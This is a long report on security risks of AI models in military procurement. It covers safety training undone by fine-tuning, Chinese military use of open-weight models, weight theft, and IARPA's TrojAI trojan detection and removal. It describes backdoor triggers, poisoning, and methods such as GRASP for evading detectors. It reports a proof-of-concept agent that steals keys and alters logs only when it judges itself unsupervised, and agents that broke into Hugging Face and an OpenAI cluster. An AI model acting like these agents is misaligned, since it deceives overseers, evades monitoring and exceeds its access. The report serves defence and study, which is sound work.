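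A commercial model has two kinds of safeguard. Some surround the model, such as identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and staff who look for suspicious accounts. The developer operates these, so they are lost when someone runs the model elsewhere. Others are trained into the model and are copied with it. DeepSeek R1, for example, still refused many of CrowdStrike's requests that mentioned Falun Gong when it ran without the filters of DeepSeek's app.

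Those refusals came from the second kind of safeguard, which post-training builds into the weights. Such safeguards remain in a copy, but the holder can change them. Training a model to refuse a request mostly teaches it when not to answer and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can reverse the refusals with far less effort than it would take to teach the model the subject. In the notation used earlier, the holder replaces *θ* with *θ′*, which answers ordinary questions as before but also answers the forbidden ones. Checking a digital signature would show that the file had changed, but the holder has no reason to check because they made the change.

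A study in *Nature* indicates how little data can undo safety training. According to Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 on a small set of dangerous examples, and both became more likely to give dangerous answers on unrelated topics. Other researchers have seen the effect in Meta's Llama and in DeepSeek's models. However, an army would want a model that obeys and would have little use for a generally erratic one. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the researchers had to use OpenAI's training service, where the company can inspect the examples and delete the altered version. No company has that control over a copy of Qwen on a private computer.

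A developer can make a limit harder to remove by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data, so that whoever holds the model would have to supply the missing knowledge. That could work for a narrow subject such as a particular chemical process. It's much less practical for hacking, which relies on the same understanding of software that makes a model useful to programmers.

### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

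Open weights are model files that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Whoever downloads them has a complete model and can run it offline and train it on secret data without showing that data to a foreign company. They lack only the developer's later versions, which may also be public, and any abilities the developer keeps for its closed products. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and it can withdraw permission to use the model only through the licence.

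The first widely reported military case was "ChatBIT", a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, which was the subject of a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024) in November 2024. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Sciences, had described it in a paper that June. They built it on Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had published in 2023. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use. Mobile World Live's *Chinese researchers employ Meta AI Llama model* adds that Meta rejected the allegation about its model. The paper shows that researchers built a prototype, but doesn't show that any headquarters used it. The case also shows that a licence can't stop someone beyond the reach of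 the courts that would enforce it, a weakness that RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, also stresses.

Later evidence points mainly to Chinese models. Taiwan News reports that about a dozen tenders from organisations linked to the People's Liberation Army mentioned DeepSeek in 2025. It also cites analysts who see this as a push for "algorithmic sovereignty", or less reliance on foreign technology. One document in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* requests a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

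A US House report of November 2026 adds newer records. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a military notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise hacking, and asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another notice, from October 2024, requested models from the Chinese company Zhipu for a military office network. The House committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that these visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

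Tenders show what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what it gets. The committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not establish whether anyone fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that scout in packs. Chinese officers also disagree about how useful the models are. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that powerful institutions favour deploying DeepSeek, while others remain sceptical.

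The change of supplier nevertheless matters for policy. Meta could have denied ChatBIT's developers their base model by not publishing Llama 2 in 2023. By 2026 the Chinese military could choose among several domestic models, so keeping the next American model closed would deprive it of much less, though it would still make a difference if that model were considerably better.

### Theft of weights

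A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets everything in it, including abilities that the developer withholds from the public. As of December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only moderately reassuring, because a victim may never notice that someone has copied a file, and one that does has commercial and diplomatic reasons to say nothing. In 2024, according to Axios, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Those secrets concerned the technology of Google's AI data centres, not model weights, but an insider with different access could have taken weights.

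The size of the file gives the developer some protection. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. The time needed to copy it out depends on the connection:

- at 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours
- at 10 megabits per second: 16 trillion bits ÷ 10 million = 1.6 million seconds, or about 19 days

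A developer that strictly limits how much data can leave the computers holding its weights gains time to notice a theft. Compressing the weights to four bits each would cut both times to a quarter. RAND's security levels, which grade the protection of weights by the strongest attacker it should stop, build on measures such as limits on outgoing data.

The thief then needs hardware, though far less than it would take to train the model. Holding two terabytes in memory takes about 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, which any serious intelligence service could obtain. Running thousands of copies at once, as a large hacking campaign might require, is harder for a country with limited access to advanced chips. The thief also doesn't get the training data or the expertise to build a successor, and has to supply its own harness if it wants an agent. The developer continues to improve its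 model, but the stolen version stays the same unless the thief can train it further.

Theft creates a second problem for an armed force that uses the same model. The thief can use the weights to find inputs that mislead the model, then try them on the military's untouched copy. In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, full knowledge of a model helped an attacker, but most of the damage was possible without it. If the developer knows of the theft, it can retrain the deployed version so that the thief's attacks work less well against it, but it can do nothing about the stolen copy.

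In July 2026, members of two US House committees took part in a war game about China obtaining AI with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The scenario began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, followed by attacks on American ports and freight railways. The organisers wrote the scenario, so it shows what they fear but is weak evidence of how likely those events are.

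### The dispute over open weights

The case for restricting open weights starts from the fact that a developer can't recall them once they are published. If it discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, any army, criminal or terrorist group that has the model can keep using it. ChatBIT and the DeepSeek tenders are evidence that military researchers will use whatever models are available, but not that an open model has yet given an army an ability it would otherwise have lacked.

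Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, also worry about proliferation but don't think withholding weights prevents it. They argue that debate about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI. Commercial models train on large amounts of personal data, which could help an opponent monitor people or draw up target lists. Attackers can extract training data or imitate a model through its answers alone, so Khlaaf and colleagues see the risk in both open and closed models. They would remove personal data from the training of commercial models, and think it may be necessary to separate military AI from such models altogether.

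The distillation campaigns support part of this argument, because Chinese companies obtained useful abilities from models whose weights they never had. But Khlaaf and colleagues go too far in calling discussion of publishing weights "futile". An imitator needs millions of exchanges with a model, risks discovery and ends up with a partial copy, whereas anyone can download the whole model if its weights are open. Whoever holds the weights can also make unlimited, unmonitored attempts to extract personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues' evidence is weakest on the central step from personal data in a commercial model to a target list. They cite the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say contributed to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza, but acknowledge that none is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind their argument is about.

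Defenders of open weights point out that anyone can test a published model, as CrowdStrike did with R1 without asking DeepSeek. This is an advantage over a hosted model, whose supplier can change it or refuse access. But a tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can miss the backdoor even in an open model, and developers who publish weights rarely publish the training data.

A second advantage is independence from a single supplier. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards of closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with the investigation. It used a Chinese model for the forensic analysis instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An armed force with its own copy of a model can keep one tested version for years, and no supplier can alter it or switch it off. Such a buyer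 wants this freedom from the developer's control, and an opponent benefits from it in the same way.

The argument that restrictions achieve little also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that William Hannas of Georgetown University doubted in 2024 that the United States could keep China out, because the two countries' scientists work together too closely. The House investigation found that American companies increasingly adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are competitive and much cheaper. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. This is good evidence that the gap is small enough for commercial programming, but weaker evidence about the hardest cyber operations, for which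 a state-sponsored group still chose Claude in 2025.

Distillation may also help keep the lag short. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, better protection of closed models would lengthen the lag, and restricting open American models would deny an opponent more than it would now. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models and supports export controls on chips. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the answers collected from American models, which only the Chinese companies can do.

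Even a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair the software flaws that a new model can find. A delay helps much less against surveillance and targeting, where older models may be good enough and no software update will protect the people whose data the models contain. Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal to separate military and commercial AI is more relevant to that problem, but the Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction by putting the leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

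## Finding and removing hidden behaviour

A military buyer often receives a finished model without its training data or any record of how the developer trained it. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, set up a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors under those conditions. The programme began with detection in 2020 and added removal in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), its final report, concludes that detectors can find many planted backdoors, or trojans, but that nobody can yet be certain of having removed one.

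### How TrojAI tested detectors

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several partner laboratories ran the tests. They trained 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights, and put a trojan in about half of them. Each round of tests covered one kind of task, such as recognising road signs or answering questions about a text.

NIST divided each round's models into sets. The research teams built their detectors with the first set, and NIST kept the second on its own computers for scoring. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran on the withheld models without a network connection. The teams never saw these models, but they could submit a new version of their detector roughly every 12 hours, which let them tune it to the withheld set by trial and error. In most rounds NIST kept a third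 set to check for this.

The number of example models fell from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. This made the test more realistic, because few buyers have hundreds of similar models for calibrating a detector.

If a model misreads a road sign with a sticker on it, someone may have planted that behaviour as a trojan, or the model may just be poorly trained. To help separate the two cases, NIST trained its models to be accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. The teams' detectors still mistook ordinary errors for trojans throughout the programme.

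### How NIST scored them

A detector gives each model a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a model counts as suspicious. Two rates describe the result:

- detection rate = trojaned models flagged ÷ all trojaned models
- false-alarm rate = clean models flagged ÷ all clean models

Lowering the threshold catches more trojans but also flags more clean models. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89.

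NIST originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a probability *p* of containing a trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). That is 2.3 for a probability of 90% and 6.9 for 99.9%, although both verdicts are equally wrong. Teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, so NIST switched to AUC. The drawback for buyers is that AUC averages over all thresholds, whereas a buyer has to choose one and deal with its false alarms.

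### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a trojan in a network's weights without running the network. A team calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the largest weight and the spread. It then trains a second, much simpler model to use these statistics to tell clean networks from trojaned ones.

Some trojans leave a trace in the weights of a model's last layer. If a trigger makes a classifier label any vehicle "friendly", the last layer has to accept a much wider range of inputs for "friendly" than for other labels. The weights leading to that label can then add up to an unusually large total, which a standard statistical test for outliers can detect.

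The method can be fast. One team's detector processed a whole round of malware classifiers in about ten minutes, though a round of object-detection models took 34 hours. The method works best when every model in a round started from the same pretrained network, because the detector can then subtract the original weights and examine only what changed.

Comparing models that started from different random weights is harder, because many arrangements of weights can store the same function. An attacker can also reorder the neurons in a layer, which moves the weights around without changing any output. To deal with this, one team sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing models. On models from a separate competition that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about where each weight was, and for one type of TrojAI image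 model the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

Detection also became less accurate as models grew. A large network that performs a simple task has many weights it hardly uses, so a trojan can be spread thinly among them. Even when the method works, it gives the buyer only a probability that something is wrong, not a trigger that an engineer could test.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the detector searches for a small change *δ* that makes the model give the same wrong label *t* to many different images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. In the notation used earlier, it minimises

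(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*, *θ*), *t*) + *λ*|*δ*|

Here *L* measures how far the model's output is from the label *t*, |*δ*| is the size of the change, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The detector starts with a random *δ*, calculates how each pixel affects the total, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. Most models need a large change before they give every image the same label. If a patch of a few pixels is enough, the model probably has a trojan, and the patch is evidence that an engineer can test.

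The search is slow because the detector has to repeat it for every label an attacker might have chosen. In object detection, where one image contains many objects, it also has to try different positions. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in a 2022 round with a ten-minute limit. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by running many short searches and continuing only the promising ones.

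Text presents another difficulty because the detector can't improve its guess in small steps, as it can with an image by making a pixel slightly brighter. It can't replace "truck" with a word that is slightly closer to "tank", for example. To get around this, the Purdue team let the search use weighted mixtures of words, then gradually forced each mixture towards a single word.

The best scores for trigger inversion were between 0.91 and 0.93 in the programme's first image rounds, in 2020 and 2021, and between 0.92 and 0.95 in the text rounds of 2021 and early 2022. Later rounds allow a comparison with weight analysis. The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach.

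| Task and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
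| Language models, April 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for the larger models of the later rounds. The table supports this for the second object-detection round, which mixed several data sets and model designs, but weight analysis did as well or better in most of the other rounds. The right-hand column makes these methods look somewhat better than they are, because it comes from a list of 17 rounds in which they performed acceptably, out of about 25 detection rounds.

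The perfect score for navigation agents came from a detector that measured how much each part of an agent's view influenced its next move, without searching for a trigger. The agents had to cross a grid without entering lava. In a clean agent, nearby lava counted strongly against moving towards it, but in a trojaned agent this effect was missing. The detector also worked without adjustment in a second, randomised version of the game. That was unusual, since a detector built for one kind of AI generally needed a lot of further work to handle another.

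Attackers can adapt too. Researchers in the programme designed a training method called GRASP that changes how a trojaned model responds to inputs close to its trigger, so that a step-by-step search no longer finds the trigger but the trojan still works. A detector's score against earlier trojans therefore overestimates how well it will do against an intelligence service that has read the same research.

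### Natural trojans

A model can acquire a trigger without anyone planting it. If most of the cows in its training images stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. A targeting model might similarly learn to associate launchers with snow if its training images of launchers came from winter exercises. An opponent who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

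Trigger inversion finds both kinds because it searches for any small change that reliably produces the wrong answer. To separate them, the Purdue team built a tool called Ex-Ray. It first identifies the neurons that distinguish two kinds of object, such as trucks and tanks, in clean images, and then the neurons through which the suspicious trigger turns a truck into a tank. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the trigger probably exploits an ordinary difference between trucks and tanks, and Ex-Ray classes it as natural. Adding this step improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

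Sabotage can be much harder to distinguish from careless labelling when the attacker chooses a trigger that already occurs in ordinary images. In one published attack, the trigger was a natural feature such as a red car, and the attacker mislabelled a small share of the images that contained it without altering the images themselves.

A trojan needs repair whether it was planted or arose naturally, but its origin matters a great deal for what the buyer does next. A planted trojan is a reason to suspect the supplier's other products and to search for an intruder, whereas a natural one is a reason to collect better training data.

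### Why language models are harder

The perfect score for language models is based on only 12 withheld models. If six of them were clean, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would have had a 74% chance of flagging none of those six (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). The result shows that the method can work, but is little evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm among thousands of models. The programme held a larger language-model round in October 2024, with 136 withheld models, but the list of trigger-inversion results has no score for it.

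One of the two winning methods, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. Training a backdoor into a model teaches it to produce a particular sentence, so each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer, and records how the model continues. If one first word leads to the same continuation with near certainty whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model as suspect. In the Purdue team's own wider test, on 125 language models, BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work.

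All those backdoors produced a fixed text, such as a propaganda slogan or a malicious link. BAIT would probably not find a model that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it writes, because there is no single sentence to recover.

Reese and colleagues say that language models "represent a security crisis", mainly because of the number of possible inputs. The language model BERT, small and old by current standards, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A trigger of five tokens could take 30,522⁵ forms, or about 26 billion trillion. Searching over mixtures of words is faster, but it only helps if the trigger is a particular string of words. Researchers have also edited models so that a whole subject, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. Such a trigger has no particular string to search for, because people can raise a subject in countless ways.

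Weight analysis doesn't fill this gap. In the largest networks, a trojan's traces are too faint to detect statistically. A detector must also be trained on many example models, and one of the programme's image detectors gained only about ten percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in examples. Few organisations could afford to train hundreds of large language models to calibrate a detector.

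Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which a backdoored agent first inferred whether a person was supervising it, for instance from a setting that let it act without the user's confirmation. It stole private keys and altered logs only when it concluded that it was unsupervised, so a tester who supervises such an agent closely will see nothing wrong.

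The word "crisis" refers to the weakness of the defences, not to a wave of known attacks. The programme's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. That is mildly reassuring, but the detectors would miss subtler backdoors.

### What an alarm means for a procurement office

If compromised models are rare, most alarms will be false, even with a good detector. Suppose that a defence ministry screens 10,000 models, of which 10 are compromised. Its detector catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

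- real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500
- total: about 509

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are real, or about one in 57. A detector fixed at these detection and false-alarm rates would have an AUC of 0.925, close to the best scores in many TrojAI rounds. But those rounds contained about as many trojaned models as clean ones. If 5,000 of the ministry's 10,000 models were compromised, the same detector would raise 4,500 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real. A supplier can therefore quote such a test result honestly and still badly mislead the buyer about how likely an alarm is to be real.

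A procurement office should therefore treat a single alarm as a reason to examine the model more closely, not as grounds to reject it, let alone accuse the supplier. It should also budget for these examinations. If each one takes an analyst a week, 509 alarms will take one analyst about ten years.

The office can reduce the number of alarms it has to investigate by adding a second test. If the second test has the same detection and false-alarm rates and makes its errors independently, about 8 of the 9 compromised models and 25 of the 500 clean ones will fail both. About a quarter of the remaining alarms will be real. In practice, the improvement will be smaller because a natural trojan is likely to set off both tests. Trigger inversion has an advantage as the second test because it gives the analyst a specific trigger to try.

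Passing the test lowers the risk that a model is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, because one of the ten compromised models passes along with about 9,490 clean ones. That may be good enough for a translation tool in a back office. If the model helps choose targets, the office also has to consider that the compromised model it missed probably came from the most skilful attacker.

All of this depends on the share of models that are compromised, which nobody knows. An office can still distinguish between sources. If one in ten models from anonymous uploaders were compromised, two-thirds of the alarms for those models would be real. It makes sense to screen them first and to set a lower alarm threshold for them than for models whose history the office can check.

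### Why removal remains unsolved

Throwing away every suspicious model is expensive, so the second phase of TrojAI tested ways to make trojaned models safe to use. Some methods change the weights, for example by deleting neurons that seem to serve only the trojan. Others leave the weights alone and reject inputs to which the model responds strangely. A third group tries to destroy the trigger before it reaches the model, for example by slightly blurring images.

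NIST judged these methods by a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀ × *A*₁/*A*₀

*S*₀ and *S*₁ are the attack's success rates before and after treatment, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If treatment reduces the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Deleting the model would stop every attack but score zero, because *A*₁ would be zero.

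On road-sign classifiers, pruning the weights achieved a fidelity of only 0.52. The attack still worked 24% of the time, and the accuracy of clean models fell to 51%. A team at the research institute SRI got much better results by adding a second network, which compares the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images and corrects the new activity where necessary. The attack then worked only 7% of the time, and fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.97.

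This is a good result, but the trojan was still in the weights. The second network had also learned from 288 models much like those in the test. In a further experiment, the attack succeeded 18% of the time with suitable reference images and 29% of the time with images from a different setting. An army that moves a system from one region to another could easily make the mistake of using reference images from the wrong setting.

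Language models did worse. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52. Two of the seven entries reduced the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The leading entries kept the scores above 50%.

Trojans are difficult to remove partly because the same weights can support both the trojan and the model's ordinary work. Removal is also difficult to verify, because a defender may not know the trigger or how many triggers there are. NIST could measure what remained of an attack only because it had planted the trigger itself. Standard safety training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, since it failed to do so in *Sleeper Agents*.

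Removal is more promising when the model is small and the defender has examples of the trigger. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, a study led by Norway's defence research establishment, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) worked on a model that classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious. They poisoned its training data so that it always classified traffic with a particular setting as harmless. Good labelled data is scarce, so armed forces may have to train such models on public data, which exposes them to a similar risk.

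The researchers calculated how much each feature of a network connection contributed to the model's answer, then grouped connections with similar contributions. Connections that contained the trigger formed a separate group in which one feature was unusually influential. An analyst then has to judge whether this pattern is suspicious or legitimate. To remove the backdoor, the researchers traced the paths the trigger used through the model and deleted the weights at the start of those paths. They report that this eliminated the backdoor without making the model worse at its normal work.

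The model had about 10,500 weights, nearly a million times fewer than TrojAI's largest model. The method works only if the data contains the trigger, though in the experiments a trigger in 1% of the samples was enough. Høyheim and colleagues note the argument that nobody can guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

### Checks on training data and its origin

Poisoned training data contains the examples that taught the model its trigger, so someone searching the data does not have to guess the trigger. In a May 2026 study of secret loyalties, Lamerton and Roger found that screening the training data worked better than outside audits, which detected little unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured.

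Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters for poisoned text with auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from. The records are useful even when the filters fail. If investigators discover that a labelling contractor took bribes, the developer can look up every model trained on that contractor's work. Without the records, it would have to treat all its models as suspect.

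Records also protect against changes made after a data set is published. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses from which developers download the images themselves. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy a listed domain once its registration expires, then replace the images. The publisher can prevent this by recording a hash for each image, a short code calculated from the file. If the file is altered, its hash changes, and developers can reject any image whose hash doesn't match the record. As with a signature on a model, a match doesn't rule out poison that was there from the start.

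A military buyer can make these checks only on data it can see. A ministry that trains a small recognition model can check its own images and contractors. If it buys a large commercial model, it must rely on the developer's checks of the pretraining data and can examine only the data it or its integrator adds later.

### Testing the version in service

A buyer needs to know that the model in service is the one it tested, and it can check this with digital signatures. The developer calculates a hash of the model file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is unchanged. The buyer can add its own signature after testing and configure its computers to load only files that carry it.

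The buyer also has to check whose signature it is. An altered copy under a similar name, as in a demonstration called PoisonGPT, could carry a valid signature from the wrong publisher.

Fine-tuning or compressing a model creates a new file, which needs new tests as well as a new signature. In the translation experiment, compression activated the hidden fault. Compression also changes the statistics that weight analysis relies on, which can hide a trojan or make a clean model look suspicious. A detector calibrated on uncompressed models may therefore be unreliable on the compressed version that runs on a soldier's device. Checking that nobody has altered the network's design is much easier, because most models use published designs and an engineer can compare the model's design directly with the published one.

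Because no test before deployment is conclusive, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, in which the operator assumes that the model may be compromised, monitors what it does and blocks harmful actions as they happen. The operator does not need to know the trigger, but the monitor has to recognise the action as harmful. AI control is therefore better suited to catching an agent that tries to send out passwords than an analysis tool that slightly understates an enemy's strength.

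Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team, a group that attacks their own systems to find weaknesses, or a certification body to test models before critical use. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, created its SABER programme to build a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI developers' security, and private companies try to poison frontier models.

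Unlike ordinary testing, such exercises can measure how often a buyer's checks miss poisoned models, because the red team knows which models it has poisoned. Small exercises leave a lot of uncertainty, though. If a ministry's checks catch all 20 models that a red team has poisoned, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). That figure also applies only to the kinds of backdoor the red team planted.

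## Security requirements placed on AI developers

Testing can rarely prove that a finished model contains no planted fault, so a military buyer depends on how well the developer protected the model while building it. By December 2026 the United States had a law requiring the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers, a presidential order inviting developers to let the government examine new models early, and several bills that would make parts of this compulsory. Much of the debate uses terms from a scale that RAND designed for a narrower problem, the theft of model weights.

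### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or attacking outdated software. Others include bribery, extortion, having a spy apply for a job, and armed break-ins. RAND also counts distillation, which is training a new model to imitate another model's outputs, because the imitation gives the thief part of what the weights contain.

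RAND then sorted attackers into five classes and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method was for each class. It assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the method it protects against, which RAND takes to mean a rating above 1. RAND also adjusted the levels so that each has several layers of defence, in case one fails.

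| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
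| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The experts considered eight of the 38 attack methods feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. A developer that aims for SL3 therefore does not need defences against those eight.

The ratings describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the total risk. If an attacker had a 10% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The upper levels are based on weaker evidence than the lower ones. The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed about states, whose best operations rarely become public.

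### How secure developers say they are

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced protections against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups. It did not claim to stop a state that specifically targeted the company, or the most sophisticated insiders, so its claim corresponds to roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend protection for models with certain dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that the company meets those recommendations.

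RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to protect than weights because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. RAND writes that the measures at the lower levels of this second scale resemble practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but it makes no such comment about the upper levels.

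Past incidents give some idea of how well these protections work. RAND's 2024 study counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both apparently leaked through people with approved access. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Nobody has reported that they took any weights, so the incident doesn't show which security level OpenAI had reached. It is still relevant to SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders, because the agents started inside the company.

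### Why protection against theft is not enough

The same agents replaced a trusted piece of software in OpenAI's internal store with their own version. RAND's scale measures protection against such tampering only where the tampering could help someone steal weights. The 2024 study says that model integrity is important but outside the study's scope, and it leaves out data poisoning because poisoned data is unlikely to help a thief.

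Preventing theft of a model's weights largely means keeping a very large file from leaving the developer's systems. RAND considers this practical partly because weights take up terabytes and few people need to read all of them. Poisoning a model requires getting only a small amount of text into its training data. The 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues total somewhat less than two megabytes. A connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take 19 days to send out two terabytes of weights, but only a second or two to bring in those documents. The developer also collects the documents itself, along with the rest of its training data, so the attacker doesn't have to get past any security.

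A model could be stored in an SL5 facility, protected against even the most capable foreign intelligence services, and still contain a backdoor it learned from web text during training.

Vetting staff, limiting their access and checking software suppliers make both theft and tampering harder. Banerjee and Aarne found that there was no scale for integrity. Such a scale would also have to grade who can change the weights and the training data, whether a second person approves each change, and whether the developer can trace a suspicious training example back to its source.

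### In force: Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act

American law on AI security already mentions tampering as well as theft. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. It requires the Defense Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires.

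The section covers the acquired system and everything involved in developing and deploying it. It lists source code, weights, training methods and algorithms, data, and the software that evaluates whether the system is trustworthy. Including the evaluation software is sensible because an attacker who can alter the tests can stop them from detecting a backdoor.

The framework has to address these risks, among others:

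- insiders in the Pentagon's workforce
- counterfeit parts and data poisoning in the supply chain
- deliberate tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data

A developer's security must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Protection should be proportionate to the harm that stealing or tampering with the technology would cause. The strictest requirements should give the most capable systems protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's category for computers that handle intelligence work or command forces. This standard is demanding for a commercial company, but meeting it doesn't guarantee safety from attack by a state. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

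The requirements apply to suppliers through their contracts. The Pentagon must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for buying goods and services, or take similar action. Any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under an agreement with the Pentagon would then have to follow the framework. As far as possible, the Pentagon must build the framework on existing standards, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' security.

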